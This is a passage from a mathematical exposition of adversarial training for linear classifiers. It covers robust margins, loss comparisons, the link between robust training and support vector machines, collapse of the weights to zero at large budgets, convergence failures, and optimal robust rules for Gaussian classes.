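Raising w₂ increases all four margins, so every loss leads to w₂ = W. Raising w₁ by 1 adds 0.6 to three margins and subtracts 1.4 from the fourth. The total margin rises by 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4, so the linear loss also leads to w₁ = W. The resulting classifier, (W, W), has robust margins of 0.7W on three examples and −1.3W on the fourth. If these four examples are the whole population, its robust error is 25% for every W.

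With the hinge loss, the first three examples stop contributing to the loss when their robust margins reach 1. If W = 1, no robust margin can exceed 0.7, so the hinge loss gives (1, 1), as the linear loss does. The two losses give different weights once W exceeds 10/7, about 1.43. Between that value and W = 10, the hinge loss gives w₁ = (10 − W)/6, which is just large enough to bring the first three robust margins to 1.

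At W = 10 the solution is (0, 10). Every robust margin is exactly 1, so the hinge loss and the robust error are both zero. A larger W allows other solutions with zero loss, all of which are larger than (0, 10) and also have zero robust error.

With the logistic and exponential losses, w₁ stops growing earlier because the slope on the fourth example rises as its margin falls. The exponential loss gives w₁ = ½ ln(9/7), about 0.13, for any W above that value. The logistic solution is close to 0.25 when W = 1 and falls toward 0.13 as W grows. Without a cap, w₂ grows without bound while w₁ stays bounded, so the direction of the weight vector under logistic training tends to (0, 1).

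| Loss | W = 1 | W = 4 | W = 10 | Robust error is zero if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (10, 10) | never |
| Hinge | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | (0, 10) | W > 7 |
| Logistic | (0.25, 1) | (0.22, 4) | (0.18, 10) | W > 3.16 |
| Exponential | (0.13, 1) | (0.13, 4) | (0.13, 10) | W > 1.76 |

Measuring only clean error would miss part of this. The hinge solution for W = 4 classifies all four unperturbed examples correctly, with a clean margin of 1 on the fourth. The attack subtracts 0.4 × 5 = 2 from that margin and flips the prediction.

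The ranking of the losses in the table is specific to these data. Steep slopes help here because the second feature can classify the fourth example correctly. In the earlier dataset with a single faraway point, giving more influence to the worst-fitting example led to the worse classifier.

### Robust hinge training and the support vector machine

A norm-regularized support vector machine minimizes

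(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + ε‖w‖*.

Robust hinge training has the norm inside each maximum instead:

(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ + ε‖w‖*).

The second objective is never larger than the first. For nonzero w, the two are equal exactly when no clean margin exceeds 1. If an example has a clean margin above 1, the part of the attacker's budget used to lower that margin to 1 does not raise the loss.

In the four-point example, both objectives equal 0.8 at w = (0, 2), where all the clean margins are 1. At (0, 10) the regularized objective is 4 and the robust one is 0. Without a cap on the weights, the regularized machine gives (0, 2), which has the same direction as the robust solution (0, 10). If no weight can exceed 1, however, the regularized machine gives (0.5, 1) and robust training gives (1, 1), so even the directions differ.

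Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove an exact equivalence for a different attacker. Theirs has one budget c for the whole sample, so the perturbations must satisfy Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c, and the attacker can divide c among the examples in any way. If the data are not linearly separable, then for every w and intercept, the worst total hinge loss is

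Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c‖w‖*.

Setting c = nε and dividing by n gives the regularized objective above.

The proof has two steps. First, lowering a margin raises the hinge loss by at most the same amount. The attacker can lower the margins by c‖w‖* in total, so the total loss can rise by at most c‖w‖*. Second, if the data are not separable, at least one example is always on the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Its hinge loss rises by as much as its margin falls, so using the whole budget on that example raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖*.

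The second step can fail on separable data, and the unperturbed four-point sample is separable because w = (0, 1) gives every example a clean margin of 0.5. At w = (0, 10), an attacker with a joint budget of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 does best by spending it all on one example. This lowers that example's margin from 5 to −11 and raises its hinge loss from 0 to 12. The average loss over the sample is then 3, while the regularized objective is 4.

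Some later papers leave out one of these conditions:

- Bao and colleagues cite the theorem as if it covered a separate ℓ2 ball around each input.
- *Gaussian Robust Classification* gives the joint budget correctly but omits the requirement that the data not be separable.
- Nguyen and colleagues attribute a model with separate budgets to Xu and colleagues, although their own formula for it is right and keeps the norm inside each hinge.

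Adversarial training needs a separate budget for each example because robust error allows the attacker a full budget on every test input. Xu and colleagues attribute separate budgets to earlier work and criticize them as too conservative because they let the attacker perturb every example fully at once.

The theorem also concerns the norm of w, while the usual support vector machine penalizes its square. For the ℓ2 norm, the two penalties give the same set of solutions as their strengths vary, but the same solution corresponds to a different strength under each penalty, so the constant in front of a squared penalty is not an attack budget.

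The logistic loss becomes exactly a regularized loss only if the attacker has even more freedom. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) considers an attacker who can move any fraction of an example's probability, as long as the average distance moved is at most ρ and labels stay fixed. For both the hinge and the logistic loss, the worst-case average loss is then the clean average loss plus ρ‖w‖*, whether or not the data are separable. The attacker can get arbitrarily close to this value by moving a tiny fraction of one example's probability very far, to where the loss is steepest. Moving whole examples is not enough for the logistic loss, because its slope approaches 1 in magnitude only as the margin goes to minus infinity. The exponential loss keeps getting steeper as the margin falls, so this attacker could raise it without limit.

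### When every convex loss gives zero weights

With a large enough budget, adversarial training gives w = 0, which makes no useful prediction. For a classifier without an intercept, this happens at the same budget for every convex loss in the table, namely ‖u‖, the size of the label-weighted mean in the attack norm.

Suppose first that ‖u‖ ≤ ε, and let φ be any convex loss that never increases with the margin. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

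(1/n) Σᵢ φ(mᵢ − ε‖w‖*) ≥ φ(w·u − ε‖w‖*).

Hölder's inequality gives w·u ≤ ‖u‖ ‖w‖*. The average robust margin is therefore at most (‖u‖ − ε)‖w‖*, which is zero or less because ε ≥ ‖u‖. Since φ never increases, the right-hand side is at least φ(0), which is the risk at w = 0, so no other w has a lower risk.

Now suppose that ‖u‖ > ε and that φ has a negative slope at zero. Choose a w with dual norm 1 for which w·u = ‖u‖, and multiply it by a small positive number t. The robust margins become t(mᵢ − ε), so the risk initially changes at the rate

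φ′(0)(‖u‖ − ε) < 0.

A small step in this direction lowers the risk, so w = 0 is not a minimizer. The slope φ′(0) affects only how fast the risk falls.

In the four-point example, u = (0.5, 0.5), so the threshold for an ℓ∞ attack is 0.5. With an ordinary penalty λ‖w‖*, the threshold does depend on the loss. The solution is w = 0 when λ is at least |φ′(0)| ‖u‖, which is 0.5 for the linear, hinge and exponential losses and 0.25 for the logistic loss. An ℓ1 penalty of strength 0.4 therefore sets the logistic regression weights to zero on these data, while adversarial training with a budget of 0.4 leads to the direction (0, 1).

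The squared loss collapses at the same budget, even though it rises again at large margins. For adversarial linear regression, Ribeiro and colleagues proved in 2023 that w = 0 is a solution exactly when ε is at least ‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σᵢ |yᵢ|. For labels of ±1, this ratio is ‖u‖. The collapse can be useful in regression, where Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a default budget that gives zero weights when the outputs are random. If the examples have different budgets, as in the model of Nguyen and colleagues, the average budget replaces ε in the proof. The squared penalty in their objective doesn't change the threshold, because its gradient is zero at w = 0.

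Adding an intercept changes the threshold when the classes are unequal in size. With the logistic or exponential loss, the best intercept at w = 0 gives the two classes equal total slope. The same derivative calculation then shows that the weights are zero exactly when ε is at least half the distance between the class means, measured in the attack norm. Half that distance is the smallest budget that lets an attacker move both means to the same point.

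This threshold explains why Galloway and colleagues could not train a logistic regression on 3s and 7s with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. They attributed the failure to overlapping class centers. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the class means differ by at most 1 in any pixel, and the threshold, which is half the largest difference, is at most 0.5. Zero weights were therefore optimal regardless of the images.

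For the convex losses here, minimizing the adversarial risk can't make a classifier favor wrong predictions on average, despite the concern that a large budget might. A minimizer's risk is no higher than that of a classifier with zero weights and a zero intercept, so by Jensen's inequality its average robust margin can't be negative. Its average clean margin is therefore at least ε‖w‖*.

Even when training collapses to w = 0, another classifier may still withstand the attack on some examples. If the budget in the four-point example rises to 0.6, all the convex losses give w = 0, but w = (1, 0) still has a robust margin of 0.4 on three of the four examples. Its robust error of 25% is the best possible, because the four robust margins can't all be positive when ‖u‖ is below ε. The sigmoid loss isn't convex, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to it. Its average falls from 0.5 at w = 0 to about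 0.26 at w = (10, 0), where the loss on the fourth example is close to its upper limit of 1.

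## Minimising the adversarial risk, and how the procedure can fail

The formula for the worst-case attack turns adversarial training into an ordinary minimization over the weights, with the objective

F(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖*).

For the convex losses, any standard convex optimization method can minimize F. Practitioners' usual loop for neural networks also works: perturb the training data, update the weights and repeat. But it is reliable only if each update is small. If the learner fits the perturbed data completely before the next attack, training may never converge.

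### One gradient step per attack

Zou and colleagues analyze the version with small updates. In each round, the attacker finds the worst perturbation δᵢ of each example for the current weights w. The learner then takes one gradient step on the perturbed examples, treating each δᵢ as a constant even though it depends on w.

This is the same step that gradient descent on F would take. With δᵢ fixed, the gradient of the loss on one example is φ′(rᵢ) yᵢ(xᵢ + δᵢ), where rᵢ is the robust margin. The worst perturbation satisfies yᵢδᵢ = −εv, where v is the gradient of the dual norm, so this gradient equals φ′(rᵢ)(yᵢxᵢ − εv), the gradient of the closed form. Treating δᵢ as a constant does not change the gradient, because δᵢ already minimises the margin and a slight shift in it has no first-order effect.

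Where F has a kink, it has no gradient, but a convex function still has subgradients there. A vector g is a subgradient at w if F(w′) ≥ F(w) + g·(w′ − w) for every w′. Let g be the average gradient on the perturbed examples. Then, for any other weights w′,

F(w′) ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ φ(yᵢ w′·(xᵢ + δᵢ)) ≥ F(w) + g·(w′ − w).

The first inequality holds because an attacker facing w′ can cause at least as much loss as the old perturbations do. The second holds because φ is convex. For the ramp and sigmoid losses, the step is still a gradient step wherever F is smooth, but the second inequality can fail.

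Zou and colleagues use this argument to prove a guarantee. They assume that φ is convex and decreasing with a slope never steeper than 1, which holds for the linear, hinge and logistic losses but not the exponential. They also assume that every input has size at most 1 in the attack norm, and their proof assumes ε is at most 1. Given a tolerance τ and any comparison vector z, let H be 4 for ℓp attacks with p ≤ 2 and 4d for p > 2, and let the step size η be at most τ/(4H). Then, within ‖w₀ − z‖₂²/(ητ) steps from a starting point w₀, some iterate has a risk of at most F(z) + τ and is no farther from z than w₀ is.

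The proof tracks the squared distance from w to z. Each step reduces this distance by at least 2η(F(w) − F(z)) − η²H. As long as F(w) exceeds F(z) by more than τ, the reduction is more than ητ, which can't continue forever because a squared distance can't be negative.

If z has length 5, training starts at zero and τ is 0.1, the bound is 40,000 steps for an ℓ2 attack and about 31 million for an ℓ∞ attack on images with 784 pixels. These are worst cases, and real runs often need far fewer steps. The guarantee holds for some iterate, but not necessarily the last, so it makes sense to compute F during training and keep the weights that give the lowest value.

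### Faster solvers

For the hinge loss, a general-purpose solver can handle the whole problem at once. Introduce a variable ξᵢ for the loss on each example and a variable t for the norm, and minimize the average of the ξᵢ subject to

ξᵢ ≥ 0, ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + εt and t ≥ ‖w‖*.

This problem is a linear program under an ℓ∞ attack and a second-order cone program, another standard type of convex problem, under an ℓ2 attack. Solvers for these programs are accurate but become slow when there are many features.

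Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) designed faster methods for smooth losses such as the logistic, using the same extra variable for the norm. Each iteration takes a gradient step and then projects the result onto the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For an ℓ2 attack, the projection has a simple formula. For an ℓ∞ attack, it shrinks every weight toward zero by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero, which takes about as long as sorting the weights.

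| Method | Excess risk after k iterations | Extra iterations for a tenfold smaller bound |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb, then one gradient step | proportional to 1/√k | 100 times as many |
| Projected gradient descent | proportional to 1/k | 10 times as many |
| Projected gradient descent with momentum | proportional to 1/k² | about 3 times as many |
| SAGA, which uses one example per iteration and stores past gradients | proportional to 1/k | 10 times as many |

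Ribeiro and colleagues recommend SAGA for classification with many training examples and the momentum method otherwise. But in their implementation, SAGA's running time grows quickly with the size of the data, because it performs a projection for every example it visits.

They timed their solver against general-purpose solvers on regression with squared loss, for which they use a different method, a series of weighted ridge regressions. With 30 parameters, their solver and the default solver in CVXPY, a popular modeling package, both took 0.07 seconds. With 10,000 parameters, theirs took 12.9 seconds, while CVXPY took 141 seconds with its default solver and 31.6 with the commercial solver MOSEK. On a wheat genetics dataset with 504 plant lines and 55,067 features, their solver finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY had not converged after a day. The gap may be similar for classification,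 which these timings don't cover.

### Refitting after every attack

Adversarial training can fail to converge when the learner fits each round's perturbed data exactly instead of taking a single step. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for the hinge loss with a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂² under ℓ∞ attacks.

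One feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose yx = 1 for every example, the budget is 1.5 and λ is 0.1. On clean data, the learner chooses w = 1. The attacker then shifts yx from 1 to −0.5, and the best fit to the shifted data is w = −2. Against this new weight, the attacker shifts yx from 1 to 2.5, and the best fit is w = 0.4. The next attack shifts yx to −0.5 again, so the weight alternates between −2 and 0.4 forever, and clean accuracy alternates between 0% and 100%.

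After every refit, the hinge loss is zero on the data just fitted, but the true worst-case hinge loss is 6 at w = −2 and 1.2 at w = 0.4. Minimizing the closed form instead gives w = 0, with a worst-case loss of 1. The problem doesn't occur with a budget of 0.5. The attack then leaves yx at 0.5, refitting gives w = 2, and the next round changes nothing.

Balcan and colleagues prove the general result for features that are independent given the label, where feature j has mean yμⱼ. If |μⱼ| is below the budget, the attacker can always move the feature's mean to the other side of zero. The weight on that feature therefore changes sign or drops to zero from one round to the next. The squared distance between successive weight vectors is at least the sum of the squared weights on all such features, so training can converge only if those weights go to zero.

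Balcan and colleagues consider data like Zhao's, with one strong feature and many weak ones. If the budget is more than twice a weak feature's mean, an attack that reverses the feature gives it a larger mean in the opposite direction, which makes the attacked feature more useful to the learner than the original. They prove that with enough weak features and a large enough λ, the weights never converge.

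Minimizing the closed form avoids this problem. In the same setting, Balcan and colleagues prove that the exact minimizer gives zero weight to every feature whose mean is within the budget ε. Such a feature j contributes yxⱼwⱼ − ε|wⱼ| to the robust margin, which averages at most |wⱼ|(|μⱼ| − ε) and so isn't positive on average. Because the features are independent, we can hold the others fixed and apply Jensen's inequality, so setting wⱼ to zero can't raise the average hinge loss. It also lowers the penalty.

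The independence of the features matters here. Suppose instead that the first feature is y plus some noise and the second is that noise alone. The second has mean zero, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise, so a robust classifier may well use it.

The paper's experiments compare alternating training with minimizing the closed form on two tasks. The first uses synthetic data with one feature that matches the label y 70% of the time and 2,000 weak features, each with mean 0.01y and standard deviation 0.01. The second is to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. It uses five gradient steps per round.

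| Data | Attack budget | Measure | Alternating training | Closed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.02 | clean accuracy | 100% | 70% |
| Synthetic | 0.02 | robust accuracy | 0% | 70% |
| MNIST, after 10 rounds | 64/255 | robust accuracy | about 20% | about 80% |
| MNIST | 96/255 | robust accuracy | 0% | about 50% |
| MNIST | 128/255 | robust accuracy | 0% | 0% |

In the synthetic experiment, alternating training relied on the weak features, which together predict the label perfectly when there is no attack. The experiment used λ = 0.01, but the non-convergence proof would require λ above 2 for these data, so the failure occurs well outside the cases the theorem covers. In the last row, the budget is slightly above one half, so the collapse to zero weights described earlier would explain why the closed form also fails.

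On MNIST with a budget of 64/255, the weights under alternating training kept moving by about 0.3 per round, almost three times as much as with the closed form. Balcan and colleagues also varied the number of gradient steps per round. With one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. The robust accuracy of alternating training was 10 percentage points lower with two steps and almost 20 points lower with three. The subgradient argument predicts the one-step result, although Balcan and colleagues call it surprising. With one step per attack, the two methods follow the same direction, and each additional step uses perturbations that are already out of date.

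### Tiny weights and accurate predictions

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* reports that linear classifiers trained with small steps can reach perfect clean accuracy even when the attack during training is strong enough to make nearly all the data look mislabeled. This seems to contradict the result that the exact minimizer has zero weights under such attacks.

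The training procedure explains this. For its main argument, the paper uses gradient descent on the linear loss with a constant step size η, no limit on the weights and a fixed number of steps. Suppose again that a feature has an average yx of 1 and the budget is 1.5. On average, each step lowers the feature's weight by 0.5η when it is positive and raises it by 2.5η when it is negative. The weight therefore drifts down slowly, crosses zero and jumps back up. In the paper's example, it is positive in five of every six steps.

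For other budgets, the proportion can be calculated because the weight stays near zero, so its updates must average to zero. For a feature with mean μ and a budget ε greater than μ, the weight must therefore be positive on a fraction (1 + μ/ε)/2 of the steps. With μ = 1, this fraction is 5/6 for a budget of 1.5 and 52.5% for a budget of 20, and it stays above one half however large the budget.

The weights stay about as small as the step size, which is 0.001 in the experiments, so they are close to the exact minimizer and their risk is close to the minimum. Clean accuracy is still good because it depends only on the direction of w, and tiny positive weights point in a good direction. Decreasing the step size would take the weights to zero, but running longer at the same step size would not. The logistic loss produces much the same pattern because it is almost linear near zero.

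With 100 features, each with mean y and standard deviation 1, training with the linear, logistic and hinge losses reached perfect clean accuracy after about 10 passes through the data for budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4. With a budget of 10, clean accuracy averaged between 80% and 90% for the linear and logistic losses. For the hinge loss, it varied from 0% around the 80th pass to 100% around the 175th.

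With a single feature, the outcome depends even more on when training stops. The paper reports an accuracy of 84.06% at a budget of 20, close to the maximum of 84.13%. A positive weight always gives about 84% and a negative weight about 16%, so stopping at a random step would have given the lower accuracy nearly half the time. The paper also states that any classifier with only positive weights has the lowest possible error on these data. This is true for one feature but not for 100, where equal weights give almost no error but putting nearly all the weight on one feature gives an error of about 16%.

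These classifiers have very little robustness, and the paper makes no claim about it. With 100 equal weights and a budget of 1.5, the average robust margin is five standard deviations below zero, so the attack succeeds on almost every input. The clean accuracy also doesn't extend to harder problems. With budgets of 127/255 and above, a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes, stayed at 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing.

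### Checking a training run

With a convex loss, the duality gap bounds how far training is from the minimum. For any fixed perturbations within the budget, the lowest risk that any weights can achieve on the perturbed data is a lower bound on the minimum of F, because the real attacker can do at least as much damage. The value of F at the current weights is an upper bound, so the difference between the two limits how much further F can fall. If the objective includes a penalty on the weights, both bounds must include it. The fit that gives the lower bound must also be exact or nearly so, since a poor fit makes the gap look too small.

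In the one-feature example, the refitted weights give upper bounds of 6.2 and 1.208, including the penalty. The two attacks give lower bounds of only 0.2 and 0.008, so the bounds never meet. A weaker attack that shifts yx from 1 to 0, using two thirds of the budget, leaves the learner nothing to fit and raises the lower bound to 1, the true minimum. Balcan and colleagues show that this kind of perturbation, together with zero weight on the feature, forms a Nash equilibrium, where neither the attacker nor the learner can gain by changing strategy alone. Averaging the attacks over the six-step cycle produces the same perturbation, since five shifts of −1.5 and one of +1.5 average to −1.

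Weights that keep changing sign between rounds are another warning. Repeating the run with a smaller step size and a single step per attack can help identify the cause. If the movement shrinks in proportion to the step size, the weights are probably oscillating around a minimum. If large swings appear only when the learner takes many steps per attack, it is fitting outdated perturbations. On robustly separable data, the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit even when training is working, so it is better to compare their directions than their lengths.

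Robust margins take the least computation to check, because yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖* needs only one pass through the data and no simulated attack. They are correct only if computed with the current weights. In the example, w = −2 has a margin of 1 on the perturbed data it was fitted to, but its true robust margin is −5. The share of held-out examples with a robust margin of zero or less estimates the robust error. If the average worst-case loss on the training data is above φ(0), the classifier has a worse training objective than zero weights would. If ‖w‖* is close to the step size, the budget has probably passed the collapse threshold, and high clean accuracy is not evidence of robustness.

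## Training with the linear loss

Under the linear loss, the data affect adversarial training only through the label-weighted mean u, and training maximizes

w·u − ε‖w‖*

within whatever limit applies to w. After one pass through the data to compute u, the learner can discard the examples and solve the problem for any attack budget.

Two samples with the same u therefore give the same classifier, even if the best classifier for each is different. In the earlier four-point example, u is (0.5, 0.5), and the linear-loss classifier misclassifies one of the four examples under attack. If yx were (0.5, 0.5) for all four examples, training would give the same weights, but the classifier would get all four right under every attack.

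### How the limit on the weights decides the classifier

Different limits on w give different classifiers from the same u, although *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* introduces the limit only to keep the objective bounded. The examples below use u = (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.3.

Suppose first that the attack is ℓ∞ and no weight can exceed W in absolute value, as in the setup of Chen and colleagues. The objective is then a sum of separate terms, uⱼwⱼ − ε|wⱼ|, one for each feature. For a given |wⱼ|, the term is largest when wⱼ has the same sign as uⱼ, and it then equals (|uⱼ| − ε)|wⱼ|. If |uⱼ| is below ε, any nonzero weight lowers the objective, so the best weight is zero. If |uⱼ| is above ε, the best weight is W times the sign of uⱼ. If |uⱼ| equals ε, all weights of that sign up to W in absolute value are equally good, as is zero. This hard threshold gives the weights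 (W, W, 0) in the example. The second feature gets as much weight as the first, although the attack leaves only 0.2 of its mean, compared with 0.6 for the first.

Now keep the ℓ∞ attack but limit the Euclidean length of w to 1. Features with |uⱼ| below ε still get zero weight. For the others, the objective is the sum of (|uⱼ| − ε)|wⱼ|, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is largest when the weights are proportional to |uⱼ| − ε. The solution therefore has the direction of η(u), where

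η(uⱼ) = sgn(uⱼ) max(0, |uⱼ| − ε).

This is a soft threshold, which moves every coordinate toward zero by ε and stops at zero. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* proves this result. In the example, η(u) = (0.6, 0.2, 0), or about (0.95, 0.32, 0) when scaled to length 1.

With an ℓ2 attack and the same Euclidean limit on w, the penalty is ε‖w‖₂, which depends only on the length of w. Among vectors of a given length, the one along u has the largest w·u, so ε doesn't affect the direction. The classifier is the same as without an attack until ε reaches ‖u‖₂, about 1.03 here, and beyond that w = 0.

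| Limit on w | No attack | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.3 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight at most 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| Euclidean length at most 1 | (0.87, 0.48, 0.10) | (0.95, 0.32, 0) | (0.87, 0.48, 0.10) |
| Sum of absolute weights at most 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

So an ℓ2 attack changes the direction if the limit applies to each weight separately. In all three columns, limiting the sum of absolute weights puts all the weight on the feature with the largest mean.

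With a Euclidean limit, the best w points along u − z for every attack norm, where z is the perturbation within the budget that is closest to u in Euclidean distance. For any w of length 1, w·z is at most ε‖w‖*, so the objective is at most w·(u − z), which is at most ‖u − z‖₂. The direction u − z reaches this bound because no perturbation within the budget extends further in that direction than z. For an ℓ1 attack in the example, z = (0.3, 0, 0) and w is proportional to (0.6, 0.5, 0.1).

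A penalty can replace the limit on w. Subtracting (λ/2)‖w‖₂² from the objective gives w = η(u)/λ under an ℓ∞ attack, which has the same direction as the solution with a Euclidean limit. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, so training with no stated limit on w can still end up close to the soft threshold. If w starts at zero, each step of size s changes wⱼ by s(uⱼ − ε sgn(wⱼ)). Weights on features with |uⱼ| above ε grow almost in proportion to |uⱼ| − ε, and the others stay near zero.

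### The best robust classifier for two Gaussian classes

Using only the mean is harmless if the classes differ only in their means and the noise is the same in every direction. Suppose the two labels are equally likely and x is normally distributed around yμ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every feature. The robust margin is then normally distributed with mean w·μ − ε‖w‖* and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so

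robust error = Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖*) / (σ‖w‖₂)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The error doesn't depend on the length of w, so we can set the length to 1. Minimizing the error then means maximizing w·μ − ε‖w‖*, which is the linear-loss problem with a Euclidean limit and μ in place of u.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, the best linear classifier has weights η(μ), and its robust error is Φ(−‖η(μ)‖₂/σ). Training with the linear loss and a limit on the Euclidean norm of the weights estimates this classifier by replacing μ, the expected value of yx, with its sample average u.

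The cap on each weight does worse here. If μ = (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), σ = 0.3 and ε = 0.3, the soft threshold has a robust error of 1.8%, while the hard threshold, with weights (1, 1, 0), has a robust error of 3.0%. Even using the first feature alone, or using μ itself as the weights, gives a lower error of 2.3%. The first two features have equal noise, but the attack leaves the second with a much smaller mean, so weighting them equally adds too much of the second feature's noise.

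No nonlinear classifier can do better on these data. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, simplify an earlier proof by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal. They consider an attacker who always subtracts the same vector z from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. The problem then becomes ordinary classification of two Gaussian classes with means ±(μ − z), so no classifier's error under attack can be lower than the lowest possible error on those classes. If z is the allowed perturbation closest to μ, the classifier with the lowest error on those classes is linear with weights μ − z. No allowed attack does more damage to this classifier than shifting by z, so its error under attack equals the lower bound.

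Dan and colleagues also give an example of two problems with the same best clean error but very different best robust errors. Both have 100 features with unit variance and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6. In the first problem, every feature has mean 0.6y. In the second, one feature has mean 6y and the other 99 have mean zero. The class means are equally far apart in both, so the best clean error is the same, about one in a billion. In the first problem, the attacker can move both class means to zero, so no classifier has a robust error below 50%. In the second, the best robust error is about 3 in 100 million.

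With unlimited data from these Gaussian classes, the choice of loss doesn't affect the direction of w. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* proves this for every strictly decreasing loss when the classifier has no intercept. The robust margin has the same spread for every w of a given Euclidean length, so raising its average shifts the whole distribution upward and lowers the expected value of any decreasing loss. The logistic, exponential and sigmoid losses therefore lead to the same direction as the linear loss, as long as the budget is small enough that training doesn't collapse. The losses can still lead to different directions on a finite sample or on data that aren't spherical Gaussians.

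### Classes of unequal size

If a fraction π of the examples is positive, the best linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack keeps the same weights but needs an intercept. It predicts +1 when

x·η(μ) > (σ²/2) ln((1 − π)/π).

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* proves that this is the best linear rule. The fixed-shift argument of Dan and colleagues also works when the classes have unequal weights, so no nonlinear rule does better.

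The attack makes the class imbalance matter more, even in the ℓ2 case, where the attack doesn't change the direction. In the paper's example, with a mean of length 1, unit variance, 20% positive examples and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best threshold on x·μ rises from 0.69 for clean error to 1.39 for robust error.

| Rule | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
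| Threshold 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always predict −1 | 20% | 20% |

The best clean classifier is thus less robust than a constant prediction.

Training with the linear loss can't find either threshold. An intercept b adds b times the average label to the objective, so training pushes b toward predicting the larger class until b reaches a limit. The learner has to set the intercept in some other way, for example by comparing the number of robust errors at different thresholds. The paper proves that, for linear classifiers, the fraction of robust errors on n examples is within about √(d/n) of the true robust error, whatever the distribution of the data.

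The same paper states that the best intercept is zero for any convex loss, even when the classes are unequal in size. This is a mistake. The proof treats the average label as zero, which is true only when the classes are the same size.

### Estimating the mean from a sample

A rough estimate of μ can give a low clean error and still be useless under attack. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study this for spherical Gaussian classes, using u itself as the weight vector. The mean has length √d, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4). They prove that one example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. For an ℓ∞ attack with a constant budget ε of at most 1/4, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for a robust error of at most 1%.

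For instance, suppose each of 10,000 features has mean y and standard deviation 5, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.25. With one training example, the clean error is typically about 0.004%, but the robust error is about 50%. With four examples, the robust error typically falls to about 0.03%. The errors in the 10,000 estimated weights largely cancel in the clean margin, but not in the sum of absolute weights, which determines how much damage the attacker can do.

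A better training algorithm can't remove the need for extra data. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, when the mean is drawn at random, any learning algorithm with fewer than about ε²√d / ln d examples has an expected robust error close to 50%. This bound also applies to nonlinear classifiers.

This result depends on the Gaussian model. Schmidt and colleagues also consider features that are always +1 or −1, each agreeing with its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. But rounding each input feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any ℓ∞ attack with a budget below 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs no more data for robustness than for clean accuracy.

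Even with unlimited data, u is not the best weight vector against an ℓ∞ attack, because it converges to μ rather than to the soft threshold η(μ). Dan and colleagues simulate 50 features with unit variance and a budget of 0.1. In one of their settings, the first feature has mean 1.1y and the others have mean 0.1y. The attack can completely cancel the 49 weak features, so they add only noise. The formula for robust error gives 19.9% for weights μ and 15.9% for η(μ), which uses only the first feature. In the simulation, the excess error of the plain mean levels off above zero, while their estimator's keeps falling.

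Their estimator also uses the sample covariance matrix, so it works when the noise isn't spherical. They prove that its robust error exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to d/n, and that no estimator can improve much on this rate in the worst case.

### When the mean is not enough

If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of the margin is √(w·Σw), which replaces σ‖w‖₂ in the formula for robust error. The linear loss still gives the best robust classifier if the limit is w·Σw ≤ 1. A Euclidean limit is right only if the noise is spherical or both limits happen to give w the same direction. Only the limit can account for the noise, because u contains no information about it.

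The general solution in Dan and colleagues is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z),

where z is the allowed perturbation that minimizes (μ − z)·Σ⁻¹(μ − z). For independent features and an ℓ∞ attack, this gives wⱼ = η(μⱼ)/σⱼ², so each soft-thresholded mean is divided by the variance of its feature.

**Unequal variances.** This example keeps μ = (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, but the standard deviation is now 0.6 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. The third feature gets no weight, so its variance doesn't matter. The best classifier gives the second feature 12 times the weight of the first and has a robust error of 1.3%. The soft threshold, which comes from the Euclidean limit, has a robust error of 13.4%. The hard threshold, which comes from the cap on each weight, now does better, at 9.4%. Rescaling every feature to unit variance before training solves the problem only if each feature's budget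 is also rescaled to ε/σⱼ. Keeping a budget of ε on the rescaled features would defend against a different attack.

For ℓ2 attacks, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, writes the best classifier in a convenient form. The paper is about simplified neural networks that learn a task from examples in their input, and it uses this form as the target they should reach. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best weights are

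w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ chosen so that τ‖w‖₂ = ε.

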